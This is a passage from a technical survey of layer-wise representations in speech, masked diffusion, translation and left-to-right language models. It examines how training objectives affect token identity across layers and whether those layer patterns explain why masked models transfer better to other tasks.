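Word identity peaks in the middle layers of a speech model, where it is lowest in the text model, because a text model receives the word as input while a speech model must infer it from sound. The closest counterpart to token identity in speech is the local sound, and similarity to it falls and then rises again across the layers.

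The last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 often broke the trend. When Pasad, Chou and Livescu hid parts of the input and examined only the hidden segments, these layers followed it and contained more information about phones and words than they did with nothing hidden. Measurements on intact input can therefore misrepresent what the top layers do at hidden positions, where the model is trained to make predictions.

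Training wav2vec 2.0 further to transcribe speech removed the return towards the input: the top layers moved away from the local features, and in the 24-layer model, information about words increased in layers 19 to 24. This is strong evidence that the training target shapes the top layers, because the architecture, the direction of attention and the starting weights stayed the same. The upper layers seemed to be a poor starting point for transcription. With ten minutes of labelled speech, resetting the top three layers of the 12-layer model before this training reduced its word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%.

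A wider comparison by Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, covered 11 models with different targets. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, later added more, including Whisper, which is trained on transcripts and is not a masked model. Their results for similarity to the local features were:

| Model | Training target | Similarity in the higher layers |
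|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, XLSR-53 | Local features of the hidden segment | Rises clearly |
| HuBERT, WavLM | Cluster labels taken from a middle layer | Rises less |
| data2vec | A combination of the top few layers | Rises, then drops at the end |
| Whisper | Written text | Keeps falling |

In networks with random weights, the vectors changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone does not produce these curves. The trained models differ in their data and loss functions as well as their targets, but a finding by HuBERT's developers, cited by Pasad, Shi and Livescu, helps separate these factors. When the developers took the cluster labels from simple acoustic features instead of a middle layer, information about phones peaked at a lower layer, even though the loss function was the same.

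FaST-VGS and FaST-VGS+ both learn to match speech with images, but only FaST-VGS+ also has to recover the local features of hidden segments. According to Pasad, the representations in FaST-VGS+ return towards the input in the top layers, while those in FaST-VGS move steadily away. However, the 2022 paper describes FaST-VGS as also resembling the models that return, and gives no explanation, so this comparison is less conclusive.

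### Masking a varying share of the text

Masked diffusion language models extend the masked objective so that it can be used to write text. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains, training chooses a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. At a rate of 0.15, about 150 of 1,000 tokens are missing, and at 0.9 about 900 are. The model predicts the missing tokens from the rest, and the error for one text is

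$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $M$ is the set of masked positions and $\tilde{x}$ is the text with the masks in place. Training averages this error over texts and masking rates. To write, the model starts with a row of masks, predicts all the missing tokens, keeps some of its predictions and repeats the process.

Unlike BERT's recipe, this training has no random replacements, and visible tokens never count towards the error, so the earlier argument for rebuilding a visible word no longer applies. The top vector at a visible *dog* does not need to identify *dog*, as long as the masked positions can get the information they need.

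Even so, LLaDA, the masked diffusion model compared with Llama earlier, identifies visible words in its top layers. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the model's output step to every layer as the model solved ten school mathematics problems, then compared the predictions with the finished text. Early layers gave few correct tokens. Accuracy rose with depth both at masked positions and at those the model had already filled in, and was higher at the filled-in positions at every depth.

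This is probably because LLaDA uses the same weights at all positions, so layers that prepare a prediction at a masked token do something similar at a visible one. The residual connection also carries the visible word to later layers. Both could make the word readable at the output even though training doesn't directly reward this.

This test cannot show whether LLaDA's middle layers lose the word before rebuilding it. A visible token's starting vector identifies it, yet the output step recovers little from the early layers, probably because they store the word in a form the output step does not use. Detecting such a loss would require training a separate probe on each layer.

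At masked positions, the result also depends on how much text remains. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a small experiment with probes that predict the general class of a hidden word from LLaDA's vectors. The experiment used masking rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the probes predicted the class more accurately when fewer tokens were masked. A curve averaged over all rates would therefore combine cases where the context nearly determines the word with cases where the context gives little information about it.

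### Similar layers are not idle layers

Besides the similarity between LLaDA's lower layers, Goel and colleagues measured how similar neighbouring tokens' vectors are within a layer. In the first half of LLaDA, the cosine similarity between neighbours was above 0.9, while in Qwen2.5 the vectors changed considerably from one token to the next at all depths. They conclude that LLaDA represents the whole text early on and depends less on the most recent tokens.

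The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Conzelmann and colleagues traced much of the similarity between LLaDA's layers to a single very large coordinate, and this coordinate may also make the vectors of neighbouring tokens point in similar directions. Cosine similarity between neighbours also doesn't show which tokens influence a vector. Measuring how much each earlier or later token affects a vector would be a more direct test.

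Skipping layers tests whether the similar layers matter for the model's answers. Goel and colleagues ranked the layers by how little they changed the direction of the vectors and skipped the highest-ranked ones, but never two in a row. They then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming tasks. Averaged over the four tests, the models kept the following shares of their original scores:

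| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base | Dream-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 4% | 5% |

LLaDA has 32 layers and the other models have 28, but this difference is too small to explain the gap. LLaDA tolerates the loss of scattered layers much better than the other models, but its tolerance depends on which layers are skipped. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on one mathematics test when no two were adjacent, but 40% when Goel and colleagues skipped the eight most similar layers.

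Zhong and colleagues removed LLaDA's first four layers, and its accuracy on their ten problems fell from 70% to zero. Without layers 15 to 18, it still solved 30%. The first attention step was especially important. Ten problems are too few for precise estimates, but the complete failure shows that the lower layers are not redundant as a group. A single layer that is similar to its neighbours may still be dispensable because they can compensate for it.

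This also limits the comparison with the 2019 phases. LLaDA's dependence on the first attention step suggests that it takes in more than a little context in the lower layers, even though its representations change direction only slightly there.

### The lasting effect of left-to-right training

Goel and colleagues found that Dream-7B, a diffusion model that started with Qwen2.5's weights, resembles Qwen2.5 rather than LLaDA, both from layer to layer and from token to token. Dream-7B shares its current objective and direction of attention with LLaDA, so these alone do not determine the pattern across layers.

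The results for skipped layers are less consistent. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more robust than Qwen2.5, and Dream's base version did keep more of its score with four or six layers skipped. But the instruction-tuned version, which is the fairer match for the Qwen2.5 model they tested, did worse than Qwen2.5 with four layers skipped and about as badly with six.

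In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found another possible sign that Dream's earlier left-to-right training still affects it. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break vectors down into more interpretable features, to track when a text's topic emerges as diffusion models fill in the masks. In MDLM, a small diffusion model, half of the change in topic features happened in the first 2% of the steps. In Dream, all of it happened in the last quarter, which they think is probably due to its left-to-right starting weights. They measured change across generation steps rather than layers, so their result is evidence of a lasting effect from the earlier training but not of the specific layer pattern.

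LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and amount of training, and Goel and colleagues tested only one large diffusion model trained from scratch. The contrast between LLaDA and Qwen2.5 therefore cannot be attributed to the objective alone. The similarity between Dream and Qwen2.5 is more informative because it persisted after both the objective and the direction of attention changed. The 2019 models all started from the same random weights, so their curves do not show how a model changes when it switches objectives after extensive training.

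## Translation encoders: adding context while keeping the word

In the 2019 translation encoder, the estimated MI between a token and its vector falls from layer to layer, but much less sharply than in the left-to-right model. The vectors for occurrences of *is*, *are*, *was* and *were* also mix less in the higher layers than in the left-to-right model.

The encoder also preserves information about token position best of the three models. When Voita and colleagues plotted occurrences of *it* and coloured them by their position in the sentence, the order was still visible at the top layer. Tokens also remain grouped by CCG supertag at the top layer, whereas this grouping weakens in the upper layers of the masked model. The encoder therefore adds grammatical context while losing little of the original information, which is consistent with its representations changing less at each successive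 layer.

Voita and colleagues attribute this to the information the decoder needs. To translate *the dog bit the man* as *der Hund biss den Mann*, it needs information about which words the sentence contains and the order of the two nouns. If the nouns were swapped, the German sentence would have to change even though the English words would be the same.

This explains why the encoder's output as a whole should contain the words and their order. But because the decoder can attend to every vector, the information that identifies *dog* wouldn't have to be in the vector at *dog*. The residual connection would keep it there by default.

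The comparison also leaves out the decoder, the half of the translation model that makes the predictions. Its vectors are used to predict the next German token from the earlier ones, much as in a left-to-right model, so they may well lose information about the current German token in higher layers.

### Word translations, layer by layer

Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, examined both halves of an English-German model with the same base design, six encoder layers and six decoder layers. They tested how well each layer's vectors predict the German words:

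1. Freeze the trained model and take the encoder's vectors at one layer.
2. Combine the decoder's 48 sets of attention weights (six layers with eight heads each) into one table that links German positions to English ones.
3. For each German position, average the English vectors using these weights.
4. Apply a learned linear map and the decoder's own output step, and check whether the top choice is the correct German token.

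For the decoder, which already has one vector per German position, only the last step is necessary.

| Correct German tokens | Starting vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 40.7% | 41.9% | 43.8% | 45.5% | 47.1% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Decoder | 13.7% | 20.5% | 26.1% | 34.1% | 55.0% | 66.1% | 70.8% |

The encoder's starting vectors already allow many correct translations, and six layers of context add only 8.5 points. This is consistent with the English word staying in its vector while context helps to choose between its translations. Some of the score comes from the method itself, since an encoder with random weights reached 23.7% because the attention weights still came from the trained model. But that encoder scored the same at the bottom and the top, so the method does not cause the rise. A Czech-English model's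 score rose similarly, from 41.9% to 49.4%.

Xu and colleagues also tried translating with the encoder's top layer and the output step, without the rest of the decoder. This scored 13.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, against 33.3 for the full model. The gap was much smaller when only single words were counted, 48.6 against 62.0. The encoder's vectors supply many of the German words, but in English order.

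In the decoder, the prediction forms mostly in layers 4 and 5. Skipping attention to the English sentence in layer 4 lowered that layer's accuracy by 19.7 points, and skipping attention to the earlier German tokens lowered it by 15.6. The prediction builds up across layers much as it does in a left-to-right model. Xu and colleagues tested only for the token the decoder should write next, so it remains a guess that the decoder also loses information about the current German token, as a left-to-right model does about its current token.

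### One encoder for many languages

A multilingual translation model uses the same encoder for many source languages, and a tag in front of the sentence usually specifies the target language. In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) studied a model trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs to translate between English and 102 other languages. They took nearly 3,000 sentences available in all the languages, averaged the vectors within each sentence, and used SVCCA to compare the languages at every layer.

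Representations of different source languages became more similar towards the top of the encoder when the target was English. When the source was English, representations of the same sentence diverged depending on the target language. The encoder thus adapts its output to the target language.

Related languages grouped together, and the writing system mattered less in deeper layers. Serbian and Croatian are an extreme case, because the data has Serbian in Cyrillic and Croatian in Roman script, and the two share no vocabulary items. They were still each other's nearest neighbours in the starting vectors, and they nearly coincided in the top layer.

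Averaging a sentence's vectors removes the information about which vector holds which word, so these results can't confirm the 2019 pattern. Averaging also affects the curves. When Kudugunta and colleagues compared individual tokens, the English vectors still drifted apart in the lower layers, but not at the top. They suspect this is an artefact, because the token-level comparison does not match up corresponding words.

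Some researchers had concluded that encoders produce language-neutral vectors, and others that the vectors take on features of the target language. Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024), in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, reconciled the two views by asking models to translate sentences into the language they were already in, which the models had never done in training. The encoder's representations of English sentences with English as the target served as a reference. When the models translated other languages into English, the representations moved closer to this reference through the encoder's layers. At the output, tokens with the same meaning clustered together whatever their source language. In this account, the languages align, but in a region specific to the target language.

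In the same test, reconstructed English sentences had a BLEU score of 73.5 on one data set, compared with 44.0 for German-to-English translation. Short sentences came back intact and long ones with a few words changed, so the encoder evidently preserves most of the wording. On another data set, reconstructed Turkish sentences scored only 36.6.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) follows single words through the 12-layer encoder of a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages. Mathewson inserted words for 101 basic concepts into a fixed English sentence and compared each concept across 39 languages. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.35 after the first layer to 0.86 after the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 after the last.

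Between the seventh and eleventh layers, the encoder moved translations such as *dog* and *Hund* closer together but kept different concepts such as *dog* and *cat* apart. The distance between languages for the same concept fell from 0.24 to 0.14, while the average distance between concepts stayed at about 0.46. The shared English sentence contributes to the similarity, but the ranking of the concepts was much the same when Mathewson used the words alone.

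*Dog* and *Hund* are different tokens, so a clustering estimate of mutual information with token identity would fall as their representations converge, even if the encoder kept all the information needed for translation. The 2019 encoder received only English input, which makes it harder to tell whether it preserved the token or just its meaning.

### Cutting the tie between vector and word

In *Improving Zero-Shot Translation by Disentangling Positional Information*, Liu, Niehues and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that tests whether a decoder needs each word to stay in its own vector, although they had a different aim. They trained models to translate between English and several other languages, then tested them on pairs not seen in training, such as Italian to Dutch. They thought that encoder vectors tied to the source language's word order are hard to use for a new pair.

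Researchers removed the residual connection around the attention step in one middle encoder layer. Each vector's content then has to come through attention, which can draw on any position. They trained linear probes to predict the input token and its position from the encoder's top-layer vector. The table compares the standard and modified models on two data sets, IWSLT and Europarl.

| | IWSLT, standard | IWSLT, modified | Europarl, standard | Europarl, modified |
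|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token identified | 99.9% | 48.5% | 99.5% | 71.6% |
| Position identified | 93.3% | 51.4% | 85.1% | 22.5% |
| BLEU, pairs seen in training | 29.8 | 29.4 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| BLEU, unseen pairs | 10.8 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 26.7 |

The probes recovered almost every token from the standard models, which strongly supports the 2019 finding. But the modified models translated the familiar pairs almost as well, even though the IWSLT probe identified fewer than half of the tokens. A decoder apparently needs the encoder's output to contain the words and their order, but not to keep each word at its own position.

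This changes the explanation for the 2019 curve. Retention in the translation encoder seems to come largely from the residual connection, and the translation objective puts little pressure on the network to counteract it. Next-token prediction puts more pressure on the network, because leftover content in the top vector disturbs the prediction. The objective can therefore still explain the difference between the models, even if translation does not strictly require what the encoder keeps.

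The gains on unseen pairs are weaker evidence about position, because they come partly from avoiding a common error of the standard models, which often answered in English instead of the requested language. Liu and colleagues also tried variational dropout, which switches off the same coordinates at every position of a sentence during training. On Europarl, it raised the score for unseen pairs from 8.2 to 25.1 with all residual connections in place. They think it also loosens the tie to position, but the scores alone can't show this.

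Removing position information indiscriminately is not the best option. In *TPDM*, Chen, Zhang and Fu (2023) trained models on United Nations texts in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and English. In one encoder layer, they split each token's vector into a part for meaning and a part for position, trained the two to share as little information as possible, and passed on only the meaning part.

| | BLEU, pairs seen in training | BLEU, unseen pairs |
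|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 48.3 | 21.6 |
| One residual connection removed | 47.4 | 29.8 |
| Meaning and position separated | 47.8 | 31.8 |

A model that received no position information did poorly on both kinds of pair. It still learned to infer some positions, especially those of punctuation, numbers and capitalised words. Chen and colleagues conclude that position matters more for such tokens than for others. In the standard model, position became harder to read from the encoder as training went on. So a translation encoder also discards some position information, even if it keeps more than the two language models of 2019.

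### Translation in large left-to-right models

General left-to-right models now do much translation without a separate encoder. In a prompt such as *English: book - Chinese:*, the same layers process *book* and generate its translation. The vector at *book* is also used to predict the next token of the prompt, so training can favor keeping less information about *book* itself in later layers.

A translation decoder reads only the encoder's top layer, so that layer must still contain whatever the decoder needs. In a left-to-right model, later tokens attend to *book* at every layer, so its vector has to keep the word only until they have read it.

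In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) located this transfer in the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B. They replaced the output of individual attention heads with their output on a prompt that did not ask for a translation. This had a clear effect for fewer than 5% of the heads, most of them in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Some of these heads attend directly to the source word.

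At the position where the model writes the translation, the input to the feed-forward step showed almost no similarity to the source word in layers 1 to 14. The similarity rose sharply between layers 15 and 25 and then declined. The vector at *book* must therefore still make the word available around the middle of the network. Zhang and colleagues measured only the writing position, so their results don't show what happens to the vector at *book* in higher layers. Feucht and colleagues' probes of ordinary text in the same model suggest that the word gradually becomes harder to read.

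*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) also follows the writing position, with prompts that differ in word order, language and content. One asks Llama 3 8B for the French version of *the green car*, which continues with the noun *voiture*. Another asks for the Dutch version of *the red chair*, which continues with the adjective *rode*. Inserting vectors from the Dutch prompt into the French one had these effects:

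| Layer of the inserted vector | Next word | What comes from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | *voiture* (French, car) | Nothing |
| From layer 14 | *verte* (French, green) | Word order |
| From layer 17 | *groene* (Dutch, green) | Word order and language |
| From layer 19 | *rode* (Dutch, red) | Word order, language and content |

The same sequence appeared in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, although the separate effect of word order was usually modest. These models establish the target word order before the word itself, whereas Xu and colleagues' encoder supplied words in the source order.

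Several studies report that large models translate through English. *LLM-Microscope* (2025), for example, applies the logit lens to German number words in Llama 3 8B and finds mostly English words in the middle layers. This is poor evidence that the model has replaced the German word, because the result depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) shows that, on the same vectors, the logit lens favoured English, while the tuned lens and a comparison with typical vectors of each language favoured the languages of the task.

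These measurements suggest that a large model retains a source word's identity during translation up to the middle layers, where the representations of other tokens still depend on the word. None of them tracks that identity through all the layers, and they don't show that it lasts to the top, as it did in the 2019 encoder.

Some general-purpose models also keep the encoder and decoder separate. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes one whose decoder attends to its own earlier tokens and the encoder's output in a single step. This keeps the decoder similar to that of Gemma 3, a left-to-right model, and makes Gemma 3's weights easier to reuse. The decoder still depends on the encoder's output, which favours keeping the identity of each input word in the encoder's representations. However, reused weights can also preserve the original model's layer pattern, as Dream's resemblance to Qwen2.5 shows.

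## Whether the patterns explain which objective transfers better

By 2019, masked models such as BERT were outperforming left-to-right models when researchers reused them for other tasks. Voita and colleagues hypothesized that their layer curves explained this difference, but none of their experiments reused a model for another task.

### The argument and its predictions

Written out in steps, the argument is:

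1. Someone who reuses a pretrained model normally takes the vectors of its top layer.
2. Most tasks need information about a token and about the text on both sides of it.
3. The top layer of a left-to-right model has lost much of the information about the current token and the tokens before it.
4. It also has no access to later tokens and can only guess at them.
5. The top layer of a masked model identifies the current token and can draw on both sides.

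Step 3 needs some qualification because the information is harder to read but not necessarily gone. Step 5 does too, because the masked model's top layer no longer groups its vectors as clearly by adjacent words or by CCG supertag.

The argument should apply mainly to frozen vectors, because the importance of step 3 depends on how the model is reused. When the model is frozen and a small classifier is trained on its vectors, anything that is hard to read at the top stays hard to read. Fine-tuning continues training all the model's weights on the new task, so the lower layers can change to let more of the needed information reach the top.

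It makes three predictions:

- In a left-to-right model, a middle layer should provide better features than the top layer.
- The advantage of masked models should be smaller at middle layers than at the top.
- Giving a left-to-right model access to the text on the right should close part of the gap.

### Final and middle layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested frozen vectors from every layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). These tasks represent each text as a single vector, called an embedding, and include classifying texts, grouping them by topic and judging how similar two sentences are. The models were BERT, the left-to-right Transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, a next-token model that replaces attention with a running summary of the text.

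On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth.

The number of tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model had 24 equally good layers whose scores varied independently by chance, a layer other than the last would score highest on about 23 of 24 tasks. The average gain of 16% and the repeated peak at mid-depth are better evidence. However, middle layers are not best for everything. Rizwan and colleagues found that shared wording misled Llama and Gemma models most around mid-depth.

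BERT's middle layers also gave better features than its top layer, even though the top layer has access to context on both sides and has to identify the current token. This complicates the 2019 argument. A simpler explanation for both kinds of model is that the top layer specialises in identifying one token, and few other tasks need exactly that. In that case, a weak top layer can explain the advantage of masked models only if the weakness is greater in left-to-right models. The results of Skean and colleagues can't settle this, because their models also differ in training data and size.

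### Prompt entropy

Skean and colleagues looked for the cause in how widely a text's token vectors spread out, which they call prompt entropy. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row for each token of a text. The matrix $K = ZZ^\top$ contains the dot products of all pairs of tokens, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the prompt entropy is

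$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

Two token vectors of equal length at right angles have shares of one half each and an entropy of 1 bit. If they point in the same direction, the entropy is zero.

Prompt entropy dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, more so in larger models, but stayed high throughout BERT. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-token training makes a network compress its input in the middle layers, while a model that reads the whole text at once has less need to discard information.

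Pythia's best features come from around the depth where its vectors are least spread out, as measured by prompt entropy, which suggests that compression helps. The 2019 argument instead attributes the worse features of left-to-right models to lost information. But prompt entropy measures how varied the tokens of one text are, not how well each vector identifies its word, so a layer could have low prompt entropy and still have vectors that identify their words well.

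Prompt entropy can also fall for a trivial reason. The formula doesn't subtract the average vector, so a large coordinate shared by all tokens dominates it. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have an entropy of 1 bit, but adding a third coordinate of 10 to both reduces it to about 0.05 bits, although the tokens differ as much as before. Skean and colleagues found that the mid-depth drop appears mainly after the residual additions and is mild in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps. Either real compression or a large shared coordinate carried along by the residual connection would produce this pattern. Repeating the measurement with centred vectors would help distinguish the two explanations.

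The evidence that next-token training causes the drop is mixed. Mamba is also a next-token model, but Skean and colleagues say in one place that its curves are flatter than Pythia's and in another that they change markedly, as Pythia's do. Their comparison of image models gives clearer evidence. Accuracy rose through to the final layers in four models without a next-token objective, including two that reconstruct hidden parts of an image. In AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where prompt entropy also dipped. Next-token training seems to make a mid-depth peak more likely, but BERT's results show that masked language models can have one too.

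Two versions of Llama 3 converted to bidirectional attention differed in prompt entropy. The version with only unsupervised further training had higher entropy than the original model, while the version that also had supervised training had lower entropy. Later training can therefore outweigh the effect of attention on this measure.

### Matched pairs of models

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of masked and left-to-right models at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The smaller pairs were trained on about 2 trillion tokens and the largest pair on about a third as many. The two models in each pair differed only in their objective and direction of attention.

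They also continued training each finished model with the other objective and direction of attention, for 50 billion tokens at most sizes. The table gives results for the two largest sizes. In the retrieval task, models rank passages by how well they answer a search query. MNLI tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last two columns give average scores on ten tests usually given to text-writing models, such as choosing the right ending for a story or answering trivia questions.

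| Training | Retrieval, 400M | Retrieval, 1B | MNLI, 400M | MNLI, 1B | Writing-model tests, 400M | Writing-model tests, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 42.2 | 43.4 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| Left-to-right | 39.9 | 41.7 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 53.1 | 59.0 |
| Left-to-right, then masked | 41.4 | 43.2 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 48.4 | 52.5 |
| Masked, then left-to-right | 39.7 | 40.8 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 49.1 | 52.2 |

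Masked models did better on retrieval and MNLI at every size, while left-to-right models did better on tests designed for text-generating models. A masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 on MNLI, one point more than the left-to-right model with 400 million parameters.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues covered more kinds of task with models trained on 100 billion tokens. They fine-tuned all of them with two-directional attention, so even the left-to-right models could use the whole text during the final task. Each cell gives the score of the masked model, trained with 40% of tokens hidden, followed by that of the left-to-right model:

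| Task | 210M | 610M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences or sentence pairs | 84.9 / 82.8 | 87.0 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 82.7 |
| Finding names in a text | 92.1 / 92.2 | 92.2 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 92.5 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 49.4 / 39.3 | 62.8 / 42.1 | 70.3 / 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 / 72.8 | 79.6 / 76.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 |

There was no clear gap in name finding, where the model labels each token from that token's own vector, although the 2019 argument implies there should be one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising a name takes less context than the other tasks. Fine-tuning may also have made the token's identity easy to read in the top layer again.

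The large gap in question answering probably overstates what the left-to-right models lacked. It comes mostly from ReCoRD, a test where the model picks a name from a passage to complete a sentence. The 610-million-parameter left-to-right model scored 0.4 on ReCoRD, and the masked one scored 39.9. A score near zero suggests that fine-tuning failed to teach the task at all. On SQuAD, a more standard test, the left-to-right model scored 69.4 and the masked one 77.8.

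The fine-tuning lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, during which a left-to-right model also had to learn to attend to later tokens. The MNLI scores also suggest that this was too short, since the left-to-right model with 1 billion parameters scored lower (71.9) than the one with 210 million (74.6). Weller and colleagues allowed up to four passes through the MNLI training data. Their gap between masked and left-to-right models was about 3 points at 400 million parameters, compared with 7 for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues at 610 million. Weller and colleagues also pretrained their models for longer, which could account for some of this difference.

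Neither study tested the prediction about middle layers, because both compared whole models. Weller and colleagues' models are public, so researchers could run the 32 embedding tasks on every layer of both models in each pair. If the 2019 argument is right, the two models' scores should be closest around the middle layers and differ more towards the top.

### Switching objectives during training

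If next-token training produced generally poor representations, a model that started with it should end up worse than one that used masking throughout. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found the opposite. They divided 42,000 training steps of the 610-million-parameter model between the two objectives, always starting with next-token prediction:

| Next-token steps, then masked steps | Classification | Name finding | Question answering | Retrieval |
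|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 42,000 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 10,000, then 32,000 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 21,000, then 21,000 | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 32,000, then 10,000 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 42,000, then 0 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Spending about the first quarter of training on next-token prediction gave the best result in every column, although the retrieval differences among the first four rows are within the margin of error. Even a model that spent three quarters of its training on next-token prediction roughly matched one trained only with masking. The question-answering scores vary a lot between runs because of ReCoRD, so the dip in the middle row may be noise.

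Starting with finished models gave a similar result. After 22,000 further steps of masked training, a model first trained left-to-right scored 88.4 on classification and 80.7 on retrieval. A model trained only with masking scored 87.5 and 80.5 after the same extra training, but it stayed about a point ahead on question answering.

Weller and colleagues dispute that this holds for models trained much longer. In their experiments, converted left-to-right models didn't catch up with masked ones. They think the earlier result reflects the small amount of data, because next-token training gets an error signal from every token, which is a large advantage with only 100 billion tokens.

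The amount of retraining may matter too. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues retrained for 22,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, and Weller and colleagues retrained for 50 billion. This was a third of all the tokens the model had trained on in the first study, but only about 2% in the second. Both results are consistent with the idea that a model needs more retraining the longer it has trained with the other objective. Testing this would require a model that switches objectives partway through a 2-trillion-token run.

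The conversions by Weller and colleagues also affected their two main tasks very differently. In retrieval, conversion to masked training closed all of the gap at the smallest of the six model sizes and 65% to 93% of it at the other five. On MNLI, it changed scores by half a point or less at the four smallest sizes and lowered them slightly at the two largest.

The 400-million-parameter model converted from masked to next-token training scored 89.4 on MNLI. The one converted from next-token to masked training scored 87.6, even though its latest training used the masked objective and both sides of the text. The models that started with masked training scored higher at all six sizes, so on MNLI the long first phase of training mattered more than the most recent objective. The 2019 argument doesn't explain this, because it attributes the difference to what the current objective makes the top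 layer keep or discard. It fits the retrieval results better, since those scores followed the most recent training.

### What next-token training adds to a masked model

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, studied where in the network a period of next-token training has lasting effects. They adapted masked models to medical text, training two versions on the same data. One version continued with masked training throughout. The other switched to next-token prediction with one-directional attention, then returned to masked training with two-directional attention for 10% as many tokens as the next-token phase.

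On eight French tasks, the detour raised the average score from 58.9 to 61.6 for a 150-million-parameter model and from 63.0 to 64.2 for a 350-million-parameter one. On 11 English tasks, the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie think the English gains were smaller because the English starting model had probably already been trained on medical text, while the French one had not.

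They then compared the two versions layer by layer using CKA, the similarity measure based on dot products between examples. In the lowest 8 of 22 layers, the versions differed 5 to 44 times as much as two masked runs with different random seeds. In the middle and upper layers, they differed about as much as the two masked runs. The difference in the low layers persisted when the return to masked training lasted as long as the detour.

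To find out whether the low layers mattered for the tasks, Touchent and de la Clergerie kept some layers fixed during the detour:

| Training on French medical text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Masked throughout | 58.9 |
| Detour, all layers trained | 61.6 |
| Detour, layers 0 to 7 fixed | 59.3 |
| Detour, layers 8 to 14 fixed | 61.2 |

The benefit nearly disappeared when the low layers were frozen. This suggests that next-token training teaches those layers something useful, probably because every token contributes to the error, compared with only 30% of tokens for most of training in the masked runs. However, the experiment lacks a control that freezes the low layers during purely masked training. That might also lower the score, in which case those layers would matter for learning medical vocabulary under any objective.

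The result still narrows down what could be wrong with left-to-right models. Since the low layers benefit from the objective, its disadvantages are more likely to arise in higher layers or from the missing right-hand context. The layers also have to be compatible with each other. When Touchent and de la Clergerie copied the low layers from the detour model into the purely masked one, the masked model's score on a test of medical case classification fell from 32.8 to 31.9.

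### Giving left-to-right models both sides

Removing the mask on later tokens lets a left-to-right model attend in both directions, but the model has not been trained to use those tokens, so developers usually train it further. LLM2Vec, a common method, hides some tokens and trains the model to predict each one from the vector at the position before it, as in next-token prediction. Weller and colleagues used this method for their conversions to masked training.

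Reports disagree about how much the change in attention helps:

- **Clear gain:** *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports substantially better retrieval of document images after converting two models that process both pictures and text.
- **Depends on the model:** *Causal2Vec* (2025) compared both kinds of attention on 30 MTEB data sets and found that many language models did not benefit. Most earlier successes had used the same model, Mistral-7B.
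- **Loss:** *Learn Before Represent* (2026) found one-directional attention better for embeddings in specialised fields. The model had just gone through a training stage that taught it to compress text from left to right, so the comparison favoured leaving its attention unchanged.

*Causal2Vec* also describes how to supply right-hand context without changing the language model's attention. A small bidirectional encoder first reads the text and condenses it into one vector, which goes in front of the language model's input. Every token can then attend to a summary of the whole text, including the part after that token.

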